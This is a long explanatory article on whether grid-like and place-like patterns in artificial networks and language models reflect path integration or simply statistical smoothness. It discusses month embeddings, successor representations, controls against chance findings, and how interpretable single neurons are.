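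If the change were identical for every word, it would be a very simple movement operator, with one step between two states. The models only roughly approximated this, since a cosine of 0.50 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Zeng and Wang liken the pattern to one that Courellis and colleagues found in the human hippocampus during a comparable task. The resemblance is between the geometries of whole populations and does not involve place cells or grid cells.

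The comparison between sessions is weak evidence that the geometry helps, because larger models made the inference more often and tended to have a more regular geometry. Zeng and Wang therefore trained the models in two ways. The first, training on sequences from the task, raised the proportion of sessions in which the models made the inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the geometry more regular. But this training taught the models the task directly, so the change in geometry might have been a by-product.

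The second method trained only the geometry, by making the changes between conditions more parallel, and raised the proportion to 43.2%. This is better evidence, but the training used the true rule, the correct answer and the reward to assign activity to conditions. The models might have benefited from this information rather than from the parallel directions. Applying the method to the lower layers had little effect, so the labels alone were not enough, but those layers are also further from the output. A stricter control would use the same labels to make the two rules easy to tell apart without making the changes parallel.

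## Can map-like patterns arise without any path integration?

Many language models encode the months of the year on a circle, in calendar order. The circle resembles the rings that some networks use for path integration, but a model can learn it from text without tracking any movement. Waves, rings and maps tend to appear when a network compresses data in which neighbouring items are similar. Some apparent grids are chance patterns that researchers find by searching through many units.

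### Waves from similarity alone

In a toy example, eight rooms numbered 0 to 7 form a ring, with a door between each pair of neighbours. Every door has a different colour, and the similarity of two rooms is the fraction of one room's door colours that the other also has. Each room has two doors, so its similarity is 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0 with every other room.

These similarities form an 8 by 8 matrix in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix (the patterns across the rooms that it rescales without changing their shape) are always waves. Multiplying a pattern by this matrix adds half of each neighbour's value to a room's own value. For example, a cosine wave that makes one cycle around the ring has the value 1 in room 0, 0.71 in rooms 1 and 7, and 0 in rooms 2 and 6. Room 0 becomes 1 + 0.71/2 + 0.71/2 = 1.71. Room 1 becomes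 0.71 + 1/2 + 0/2 = 1.21, which is also 1.71 times its old value. In general, a wave with k cycles has the eigenvalue 1 + cos(2πk/8).

| Cycles around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2 | 1.71 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Number of patterns | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes the constant pattern and ranks the others by eigenvalue. A network that compressed the door colours into two dimensions in this way would keep the sine and cosine with one cycle, which account for 57% of the variance, and so would place the rooms on a circle. With four dimensions, it would add the waves with two cycles and account for 90%. The data themselves don't oscillate, since each colour occurs in just two adjacent rooms. The network could also learn the same code without any movement around the ring, from photographs of the rooms in random order.

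*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar link between principal components and waves for lattices of any dimension. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on work by Shinn, warns neuroscientists that smooth or slightly shifted signals can have wave-like components even if the signals don't oscillate.

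Data along an open line also give waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analyses a walk of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. The steps are not periodic, but the principal components are cosines of time. The first completes half a cycle over the whole walk, the second completes one cycle, and so on. Plotted against each other, the first two form an arch that turns steadily in one direction. The character-count curve that Sinii and Balagansky measured in the open model Llama-3.1-8B also turns almost always in one direction, so smoothness alone could explain that turning.

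### Months, years and places

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) applies this mathematics to text. It starts from static word embeddings, which approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records how much more often each pair of words appears together than expected by chance.

Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. The months then form a ring like the eight rooms, although their similarity falls off more gradually. Karkada and colleagues prove that each principal component of the months' vectors is then a sine or cosine wave, and the two components with one cycle per year place the months on a circle.

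Real text follows this rule only approximately. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports that in a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia, the average co-occurrence at each interval predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. The first four components of the embeddings matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels.

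Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their embeddings form an open curve. In the embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years break the general pattern. The embeddings of American states vary in slow waves across the map. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, has similar geometry for months, years and states. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can read coordinates from a few such waves, and that using more waves makes the reading more precise. This helps explain why probes can recover latitude and longitude even from static word embeddings.

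Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries. On a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of sine and cosine waves, and they found these harmonics in the star positions encoded by five of the seven language models they examined. They also recovered a rough map of the sky from word counts in just four old astronomy books.

### Deleting the evidence for the circle

Karkada and colleagues then tried to break the circle. For every pair of months (excluding May, which is also a verb), they replaced the co-occurrence with the value expected by chance, which left no direct information about which months were close together. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the similarities between the months' vectors came close to the values they had replaced.

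Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. The circle still appeared when Karkada and colleagues used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. It did not appear when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

Their explanation is a shared hidden variable, the time of year. Suppose that word i is most common at time tᵢ and that its frequency at time t is

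P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is a smooth bump that is the same for every word. If words otherwise occur independently, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the interval between their peaks. The same symmetry then runs through all the seasonal vocabulary. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the leading waves. Compression is essential here, because embeddings with enough dimensions could reproduce the edited matrix, including the deleted entries.

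So the circle reflects a real cycle in the world that the text describes and does not depend on any one set of sentences. This makes a statistical origin hard to rule out. A researcher who deletes the obvious co-occurrences and still finds a circle cannot conclude that the model computed it in some other way.

### Predicting which places come next

Months have no traveller, but a similar argument applies to an animal that wanders around a room. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that place cells encode a successor representation. For each pair of places, this gives the expected number of future visits to the second from the first, with later visits counting for less. If the matrix T contains the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, the successor representation is

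M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the current visit, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

In the ring of rooms, someone who chooses doors at random moves to each neighbouring room with probability 0.5. T is therefore the earlier similarity matrix without its diagonal, and the eigenvectors of M are the same waves as before. Their eigenvalues are 1/(1 − γ cos(2πk/8)), which for γ = 0.9 gives 10, 2.75, 1, 0.61 and 0.53 for zero to four cycles. Changing the discount γ changes the weights of the waves but not their shapes.

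In this model, each place cell is most active at one location and less active further away. On a track where the animal always runs in one direction, each cell's field stretches backwards, as the fields of real place cells do. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that grid cells correspond to the eigenvectors, which are periodic across an open room. Much like recorded grids, the eigenvectors align with the sides of a square room, vary in orientation in a round one, and differ between the two halves of a trapezoid. In *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, de Cothi and Barry (2020) built a version of the model from cells that respond to boundaries, and they report that it accounts well for the effects of stretching a room or inserting a barrier.

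The eigenvectors are a poor model of the grid pattern itself, though. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that they lack hexagonal periodicity except in hexagonal environments. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that in rectangular rooms the spacing can differ between the two axes, which is unusual in real grid cells. They argue that extra constraints could fix this, because related models produce more hexagonal patterns when activity cannot be negative and the components need not be orthogonal.

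Dorrell and Whittington also object that many eigenvectors are bands or irregular blobs. They point out that each simulated module contains only two neurons, like the sine and cosine on the ring, whereas a real module contains thousands with different shifts. Finally, they note that the model produces clean grids only if the animal wanders at random, while real grids depend much less on how the animal moves.

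The successor representation does not integrate movement. Its transition matrix, T, averages over all the actions an animal might take, so it does not represent a clockwise step separately. Dorrell and Whittington report that Yu, Behrens and Burgess later showed that transition matrices for particular directions can support path integration, but this requires adding information that the original model averages away.

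The eigenvectors can still be useful to an agent that never path-integrates. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses them to predict reward. If a feature is an eigenvector of the transition matrix, its expected discounted future total is its current value times a constant, so the agent does not have to learn that total separately. Removing such features could therefore harm an agent's performance even if they had no role in tracking its movements.

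### Finding grids by looking for them

If you test enough units, some will also look like grid cells by chance. If 1% of smooth random maps pass a grid-score threshold, about 20 units in a network of 2,000 will pass it by chance.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020) make the broadest claim about grid cells in artificial networks in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*. One of their tasks, which they considered non-spatial, used images of handwritten digits and photographs of objects. They gave each image a position on a plane using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. They then trained a network to take in the image, or features extracted from it, and output the activity of 256 simulated place cells for that position.

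The network had to report a position on a map the researchers had drawn. Its units developed separate firing spots. Li and colleagues say these spots did not form typical hexagonal grids, although they describe the behaviour as grid-like in their abstract. Smoothness could easily produce such spots, because similar images have nearby positions and tend to activate the same units. The results include no comparison with blurred noise or an untrained network, and untrained vision networks are known to contain place-like units.

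Their navigation experiments are more informative. One network received a single picture of a virtual room and had to output place-cell activity for the position where the picture was taken. The network had no memory and received the pictures in shuffled order, so it could not path-integrate, yet it developed grid-like maps. In a recurrent network similar to Banino and colleagues', hexagonal patterns appeared only with slow learning and strict limits on the size of each update. Faster learning gave square patterns. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, the network learned the task well but developed no clear grid.

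Li and colleagues take how widespread these patterns are as a sign that grid codes are effective for many tasks. But they did not test whether the patterns helped the networks, and the results fit at least as well with the view that the output code and training settings produce the patterns.

### Symmetric data can supply a movement operator

A network can use a code for path integration even if the code has a statistical origin, and that origin may provide the structure that path integration needs. Suppose that moving every item one place around a ring leaves the dot products between their vectors unchanged. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection, so one fixed matrix turns each item's vector into the next item's vector. This is the movement equation, g(x + d) = W(d) g(x), and the code satisfies it even though nothing moved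 during training.

The month embeddings come close to this ideal. Storan and colleagues found that one month corresponded to a median turn of 31 degrees in the plane of the first two waves and 66 degrees in the plane of the next two, compared with ideal values of 30 and 60. Moving three months ahead therefore means turning roughly 90 degrees in the first plane and 180 in the second.

Karkada and colleagues expect language models to exploit such geometry. Claude 3.5 Haiku does so when it breaks lines of text. Whatever made its curve for the character count smooth, the model's attention heads shift that curve to compare the count with the line width.

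*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months by adding numbers, not by rotating around a circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition takes place in layer 18, at the last token of the question. The researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

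Their main evidence comes from moving activity between tasks. When they inserted activity from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. If the model had found the month by rotating around a circle, the inserted activity would have contained only the answer, February, and not 14. Across such tests, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches, and never answered with a month. Conversely, activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February".

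The model does use waves for the addition, but they represent numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The periods of 2 and 5 together determine a number's last digit, much as rings of three and five units can identify 15 positions. Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by setting these waves to a different sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. They had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal to do this, which suggests that the later layers also use other information.

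### Controls that tell the cases apart

Several controls can help determine why a map-like pattern is present and whether it has anything to do with movement.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | Analyses random maps as smooth as those of the units | High scores due to chance |
| Untrained network | Repeats the analysis with random weights | Patterns due to the input or architecture alone |
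| Altered transition statistics | Trains the network again with different routes or barriers in the same space | Patterns that only reflect which places tend to follow one another |
| Held-out moves | Tests the movement operator on starting points and movements left out of the fitting | A lookup table |
| Operator test with intervention | Shifts the code by a known movement and checks the later outputs | A code that the network does not use for movement |

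The noise maps have to be selected in the same way as the units. If a researcher displays the best 20 units out of 2,000, the right comparison is the best 20 noise maps out of 2,000. For principal components, the order of the waves is another clue. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the typical signature of smooth data, in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. A code that departs from this order needs further explanation, although the explanation could be a centre-surround training target, which favours waves of intermediate length.

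Altered transitions can help distinguish a network that learns which rooms follow one another from a path integrator. Suppose a wall replaces the door between rooms 7 and 0, and a walker who tries to pass through it stays put. For the network, the ring has become a line. Its strongest wave now has opposite values in rooms 0 and 7, so their codes are very different. A path integrator that turns 45 degrees per room would reach 315 degrees after walking the long way round from room 0 to room 7. Its code would still be only 45 degrees from where it started, because a wall does not change the distance between two places.

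This control may give mixed results. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out that real grid patterns fragment in a hairpin maze, so a code that responds to barriers could still take part in path integration. The experiment with months also shows that altering the most direct statistics may not be enough if the same information is available indirectly.

Held-out moves are a good test of whether a general operator exists, but a code whose symmetry comes from the data can also pass. Determining whether the network applies the operator then requires an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results. Feucht and colleagues could not have distinguished the explanations by changing August to October at the start of the calculation, because a model should answer "April" whether it turns a circle or adds 6 and 10. They distinguished them by inserting the result into an addition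 problem, where only addition predicted 14.

The main alternative to path integration is usually that the network works out its position afresh from what it senses, so researchers should withhold sensory input when they shift its position code.

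## What does a resemblance to brain cells add to an explanation?

Two networks can do the same computation even if only one has units that look like brain cells. Suppose a rotation Q mixes a network's units, changing its activity from g to Qg. Path integration is preserved if each movement operator W becomes QWQᵀ, where Qᵀ undoes the rotation. If the output weights also undo the rotation, every output stays the same. The same is true of any invertible mixing of the units, with its inverse in place of Qᵀ.

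A ring of three positions, with one unit for each, illustrates how much the units can change:

| Position | Original units | Units after a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.82, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.58, −0.41, 0.71 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.58, −0.41, −0.71 |

The original units are place cells. After the rotation, one unit is equally active everywhere, and the other two follow a cosine and a sine wave around the ring. Before the rotation, a step moved the activity from one unit to the next; afterward, it rotates the cosine and sine pair by 120 degrees. The vectors for any two positions are still 1.41 apart, so the positions are as easy to tell apart as before.

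A network without grid-like or place-like units may therefore still path-integrate. If a network does have such units, path integration can't fully explain them, because every rotated version of the network's code path-integrates equally well. Most rotations of a code with several grid modules would mix their lattices into irregular patterns, so something else must have aligned the individual units with the code.

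### Why single units might line up with a code

The rotation argument is exact only if the network does nothing to the activity except multiply it by matrices. Many networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. In the example, a ReLU would remove the negative values of the rotated units, so a turn of 120 degrees would no longer lead to the next position. A unit in a network with ReLUs is therefore not interchangeable with a mixture of units.

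This still doesn't explain why a single unit should represent something recognisable. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They proved that in linear codes, if activity cannot be negative and is kept as low as possible, each neuron will respond to at most one of several independent factors. Limiting activity alone would not be enough, because rotating the code leaves the sum of squared activity unchanged.

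Suppose two independent factors, such as an animal's position and the position of a food bowl, are each scaled to run from −1 to 1. A neuron that computes 0.8 times one factor minus 0.6 times the other can fall to −1.4, so 1.4 must be added to keep its activity non-negative. A neuron that responds to only one factor needs just 1 added. If all values of the factors are equally likely, the squared activities of two mixed neurons sum to 4.59 on average, compared with 2.67 for two single-factor neurons that carry the same information.

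Whittington and colleagues have corrected one of their theorems, whose published version left out necessary assumptions, including that the neurons' activity is a linear function of the factors. Their simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond the linear case. In deep networks given nonlinear data, the early layers mixed the factors and the later layers separated them.

Whittington and colleagues also trained a model to represent its position, nearby objects and the best action, and required movements to change the representation in a consistent way. With a ReLU, the model developed grid-like units that did not respond to the objects, and separate units that responded at a fixed distance and direction from them. Without the ReLU, all the units had several shapeless peaks. This explains why position has its own neurons but, as they acknowledge, not why those neurons have the maps they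 do.

Independence is a stricter condition than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that whether the best code separates two factors depends mainly on whether their extreme values can occur together. For example, a neuron might add two uncorrelated factors, each running from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, the neuron needs a constant of 2 to stay nonnegative, and the square of that constant is 4. Two separate neurons need a constant of 1 each, and their squares add up to 2. If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1, so mixing gives the smaller total. In one simulation, deleting a single data point at a corner of the range switched the best code from separate to mixed.

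Two studies of real grid cells found different effects of reward, and the placement of the rewards may explain why. Boccara and colleagues found that the cells' firing fields warped towards rewards, whereas Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice of firing fields but the cells still encoded only position. Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. Butler's group alternated fixed sites with randomly scattered rewards, so every combination was possible. When Dorrell and colleagues trained artificial networks under similar conditions, the units mixed position with reward only if the reward sites were fixed in every room.

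A researcher can mistake a neuron that responds to one factor for one that responds to several. If a mouse keeps track of three objects that tend to lie near each other and the researcher measures only two, a neuron that tracks the third object will appear to respond to both of the others.

### Do language models have the same reason?

In a transformer, the answer depends on which part of the network we examine. The layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so the rotation argument nearly holds there, and a single coordinate of the stream has no special status. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along directions in this stream, so searching the coordinates one by one for place cells would be a poor way to find it.

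MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each of their neurons, so single neurons there could correspond to meaningful quantities. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are units by giving the concepts overlapping directions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because using it everywhere would cause too much interference.

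The biological explanation only partly applies to MLP neurons. Dorrell and colleagues name the ReLU and weight decay as the machine-learning counterparts of their constraints. But many current language models have gated neurons, which multiply two signals and can be strongly negative or strongly positive. In the linear theory, the advantage of single-factor neurons comes entirely from a penalty on activity, and language models are not usually trained with one. The theory also assumes more neurons than factors, which may not be true of a model trained on much of the internet. So even if a language model's neurons are easy to interpret, the biological explanation may not be the reason.

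### Neurons that are easier to read than expected

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in language models can be studied individually. For several years, most interpretability researchers had thought they were too tangled for that. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks that many apparently unrelated responses developed from one another during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

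Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *MIT Technology Review* reported stronger doubts, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internal workings.

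In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Similarly, the places where a grid cell fires need not have anything in common, and the cell's role becomes clear only from how other cells use its activity.

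In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to predict their activity. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons. Using a description alone, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulation of the neuron's strong activity recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Text written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

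A readable neuron doesn't make the whole computation easy to follow, though. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results on the connections between neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as learned features, and used them to trace causal circuits.

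These results make it more reasonable to look for a position code in single MLP neurons, but they don't show that such a code exists or that it resembles the brain's. A neuron active around 40 characters would have a single, easily interpreted role, but finding it would not show how the model computes the count or uses it.

A researcher who finds place-like or grid-like units can test whether single units are special by applying many random rotations to the recorded activity. Each rotation replaces the units with mixtures of them, and the researcher counts how many mixtures meet the criteria used for the original units. If the count falls sharply, the code is aligned with the network's own units. If it hardly changes, almost any set of mixtures would have contained as many place-like or grid-like responses, perhaps because the inputs vary smoothly from place to place.

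### What the analogy is good for

The analogy is most useful as a source of hypotheses. A researcher who knows about grid cells will check whether units share a lattice, whether their joint activity forms a torus, and whether some of them combine position with heading. Theorists have also spent decades working out how such a system could work, so the researcher has a possible mechanism to test. If that mechanism is wrong, this is usually much easier to discover in a network than in a rat.

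Similar solutions to similar problems can also be informative. Fruit flies use ring attractors to track heading, and trained recurrent networks appear to use them to track distance along a line. The match is between mechanisms, and nobody built the rings into the networks, so it is reasonable evidence that rings suit the problem. A match in activity maps is much weaker evidence if the researchers chose a training target that favours lattices, as in the "No Free Lunch" dispute.

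Even within the brain, a solution may not carry over to a problem that looks similar. Theories that derive grid cells from path integration generally predict regular lattices in three dimensions too. But Ginosar and colleagues found no overall lattice in the cells' firing fields when they recorded from flying bats, and neither did Grieves and colleagues in climbing rats. There is even less reason to expect a lattice when a language model represents an abstract space with many dimensions.

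Another argument for taking cell types seriously is that a few facts about single cells have ruled out many theories of grid cells. The shared axes within a module, the existence of several modules and the conjunctive cells each count against some theories that produce hexagonal maps. Researchers learned these facts from small samples of a rat's grid cells, which number only in the tens of thousands.

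However, these facts were useful because they contradicted particular theories. The hexagonal pattern alone did much less to narrow down the theories, because so many of them predict it. Likewise, a resemblance to grid cells in an artificial network supports an explanation of the network only to the extent that rival explanations would not predict it. Neuroscientists also have to rely on small samples of cells because they cannot read out a whole brain, but researchers who study artificial networks don't have this limitation.

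### What a label can hide

"Grid cell" originally described a firing pattern, and using it that way for a unit in a network is harmless. But the label also brings to mind the function that grid cells are thought to have in the brain, so a researcher may assume, without testing, that the unit adds up movements. Neuroscientists call a similar mistake reverse inference, in which someone concludes from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is under way, although the region takes part in several.

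Matches are also easy to find after the fact because neuroscientists have described many cell types, including place cells, grid cells, band cells, border cells, head-direction cells, object-vector cells, conjunctive cells and lap cells. If a meaningless activity map had an independent 10% chance of resembling each of these eight types, it would have a 57% chance of resembling at least one.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of problem to a well-known false positive in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose signal appeared to predict the emotions, because it tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues note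 that common interpretability methods, including probes and sparse features, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Researchers could accept this and still use cell types, if they fixed the criteria for each type before looking at the units and reported how often random networks meet those criteria.

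The most serious challenge comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of a classic microprocessor running three video games. Engineers understand this chip completely. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Removing certain others stopped one game but not the other two, so a neuroscientist might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". But a transistor is a simple switch used in general operations such as adding numbers, and none is specific to a game. The methods found structure in the data without revealing how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording could measure and alter every part of the chip, so complete access to a network does not guarantee an explanation either.

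One objection to the chip comparison is that engineers designed the chip to run any program, whereas a network trained only to track position has had to fit its units to that task. Tuned units in a small navigation network are therefore somewhat more informative than tuned transistors, but this objection is weaker for language models, which use the same neurons for a huge range of tasks. A better objection is that Jonas and Kording mostly searched for patterns without a hypothesis about what the chip was computing. Grid-cell researchers had a hypothesis almost from the start, and it predicted details of the wiring that they later confirmed. This supports using the analogy to decide what to test, but not treating the resemblance as the result.

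### What has to be added to the label

An explanation must include an algorithm that someone could carry out without knowing the name of any cell type. For example, suppose a network has learned to track its position in a room 40 centimetres wide with two rings of band cells, one for movement east and the other for movement 60 degrees north of east. Each ring makes a full turn every 60 centimetres, and the network computes its position from the two angles. Calling some of its units grid cells would leave out how the network tracks its position.

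A stated algorithm also lets us predict what a network will do with new inputs, including errors we would not otherwise expect. If this network tracked a walk of 69 centimetres north in a larger room, the ring for east would stay where it was and the other ring would make one full turn. The network should therefore output its starting position. A network that stored its coordinates directly would not make this mistake. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested made successful predictions about new text, but only about when a neuron would be active, which is one part of an algorithm.

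Finally, interventions should have the effects that the algorithm predicts, not just change the output in a desired direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. But adding a neuron's output to the residual stream could push the model towards a topic even if the model normally relies on other neurons for it. In the network with two rings, the algorithm predicts both the direction and the size of the effect. Near the southern wall, turning only the tilted ring forward by a third of a turn should move the reported position 23 centimetres north, and a sixth of a turn should move it half as far.
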